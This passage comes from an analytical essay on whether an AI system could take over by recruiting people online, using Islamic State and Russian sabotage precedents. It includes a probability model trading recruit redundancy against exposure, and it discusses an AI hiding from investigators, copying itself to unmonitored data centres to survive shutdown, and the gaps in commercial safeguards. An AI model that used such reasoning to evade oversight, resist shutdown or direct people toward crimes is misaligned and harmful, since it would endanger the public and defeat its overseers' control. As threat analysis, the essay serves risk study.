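Some evidence on coaching comes from attackers who use chatbots by choice. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a DW report that the Inquirer republished, Dass compares chatbots with Islamic State's remote planners. He says lone attackers now turn to AI for some of the support that planners used to give, but he doesn't think AI has replaced humans in this role or makes attacks more likely to succeed. The same report describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, which sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 AI models and got usable information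 in 32 percent of cases. This evidence concerns people seeking AI help with their own plans, whereas a takeover would require people to help with an AI's plan.

The poor results so far may not last. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe a pattern in which violent groups fail with a new technology, learn as commercial versions improve, succeed for a time and then face countermeasures. They warn against treating early failures as proof that a technology doesn't work. That warning is sensible for a new site such as RentAHuman, but less helpful for Islamic State's remote plots, which had already become less frequent after countermeasures arrived. To counter AI recruiters, Yeo has suggested prohibiting AI agents from making first contact with people. An AI system that already disregarded its instructions would not obey such a rule, but platforms could use the rule to justify checking which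 accounts belong to humans.

### Reliability and exposure

Hiring more people makes an operation more likely to work and less likely to stay secret. To compare these effects, suppose an operation has five necessary tasks, each attempted by one recruit. If each task has a 0.8 probability of success, independent of the others, the probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the operation fails about two times in three even though each task will probably succeed.

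The organiser can improve the odds by giving each task to three people when only one of them needs to succeed. If each person fails independently with probability 0.2, all three fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Each task then succeeds with probability 0.992, and all five tasks succeed with probability of about 0.96.

But there are now 15 recruits. If each has a 5 percent chance of exposing the operation, by talking, getting caught or turning out to be an informant, the operation stays secret with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. The table shows how the chances of success and secrecy change with the number of recruits per task. The last column treats success and secrecy as independent.

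| Recruits per task | All five tasks succeed | Operation stays secret | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On these numbers, the organiser's chance of succeeding in secret never exceeds 50%, however many people they hire. Adding recruits beyond two per task lowers that chance.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A success rate of 0.8 is close to the 81 percent in ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report, but that figure includes many acts involving paint and posters. At the 11 percent success rate that Dass's count implies for Islamic State's plots, the organiser would need 42 recruits per task, or 210 in all, to reach 0.96. If each of the 210 had a 5 percent chance of exposing the operation, the operation would stay secret about once in 48,000 attempts.

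The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and there is no good estimate to replace it. Informants or undercover agents reached the plotter in most of the American cases that John Mueller examined, but those cases became public, and the rate among all the people a planner wrote to was probably much lower. The rate would also be lower for a recruit who rents an office than for one who buys a rifle. At 1 percent, there would be an 86 percent chance that all 15 recruits kept the secret.

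Recruits given the same task often fail for the same reason, such as bad instructions or a handler whose account the police are reading. Copies of one AI system would also fail to notice the same things, so an informant who deceived one would probably deceive the others. If the three recruits on each task always succeed or fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the chance of complete success falls from 0.96 back to 0.33. If half of each recruit's 20 percent risk of failure comes from a cause that all three share, the chance is about 0.59.

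A shared cause of failure makes backups less useful, but it can also help the organiser when many steps must all succeed. If there is one recruit per task and a single condition, such as whether the police are on alert that week, decides the outcome of all five tasks, they all succeed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.33, because the failures fall in the same weeks. Likewise, if the recruits could expose the operation only through a raid that exposed all 15 of them, it would stay secret with probability 0.95.

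Some operations don't need to stay secret. European governments have publicly blamed Russia for sabotage since at least 2024, and the sabotage has continued. If secrecy doesn't matter, the 0.46 no longer applies and the chance of success returns to 0.96, provided the tasks stay as easy after discovery. They usually get harder, because guards become more alert and platforms close accounts. If each recruit's chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.5, three recruits per task would give an overall chance of 0.51, but six would give 0.92. An organiser with plenty of recruits and no need for secrecy can therefore make up for a good deal of police work by hiring more people. This doesn't work for an organiser who has to stay hidden, because each extra recruit adds to the risk of discovery.

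An AI system's risk from exposure might fall between what the model assumes and what Russian handlers face. The model is too strict in treating every exposure as fatal, because a recruit's arrest would reveal a crime but not necessarily that an AI system had ordered it. If investigators did learn this, however, they could ask the company running the system to turn it off, while they have no similar way to stop a GRU officer in Moscow. A system that could not survive being switched off would therefore have more reason to stay hidden than any Russian handler has.

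### Isolated crimes, a lasting campaign and decisive control

"An AI system could act through people" can mean several things, and the precedents support them to very different degrees.

The most modest claim is that an AI system could get people to commit isolated crimes, and the precedents strongly support it. People have burned buildings, photographed military sites and carried bombs for correspondents they could not identify, and an AI system could have written many of the messages they received. However, there is no case in which the author was an AI system acting by itself. The safeguards in commercial models may be one reason, although the Tech Against Terrorism test suggests that they are far from complete. A capable system without safeguards, given money and enough attempts, could very likely get somebody to burn a van.

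A bolder claim is that an AI could sustain a campaign after people had discovered it. Russia, whose handlers are protected by a nuclear-armed state, has done this for several years. Islamic State's planners did it for about two, until airstrikes killed most of them. Both cases suggest that a campaign can survive the loss of its recruits quite easily, but depends on the survival of its handlers.

An AI system's survival would depend on whether it could copy itself to unmonitored computers and keep paying for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* supposes that a sufficiently advanced system could spread copies of itself across scattered data centres. Its campaign might then be harder to stop than Islamic State's, since no airstrike would remove all the planners, but a system that couldn't copy itself would be stopped when somebody found its server. Records of arson trials can't help to establish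 whether a system could spread this way, because that is a question about computer security.

The boldest claim is that an AI system could gain decisive control by recruiting people online. The precedents offer almost no support for this claim, and some are evidence against it. None of these organisers gained control of even a town by hiring or persuading strangers online. Russia's sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. Islamic State did govern territory, but it took that territory with fighters on the ground and lost it while its planners were still messaging recruits.

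Russian services and Islamic State weren't trying to take over a country with the people they recruited online, so their failure to do so is not strong evidence that it is impossible. Russian services wanted to frighten people and disrupt supplies, and Islamic State wanted deaths and publicity. A takeover would also need recruits to do different things, at least in Karnofsky's version, where they provide a safe place and the AI systems then do the research, earn the money and build the weapons. Karnofsky and the sceptics mainly disagree about whether AI systems could do all that, and cases like the warehouse fire in Leyton provide no evidence either way.
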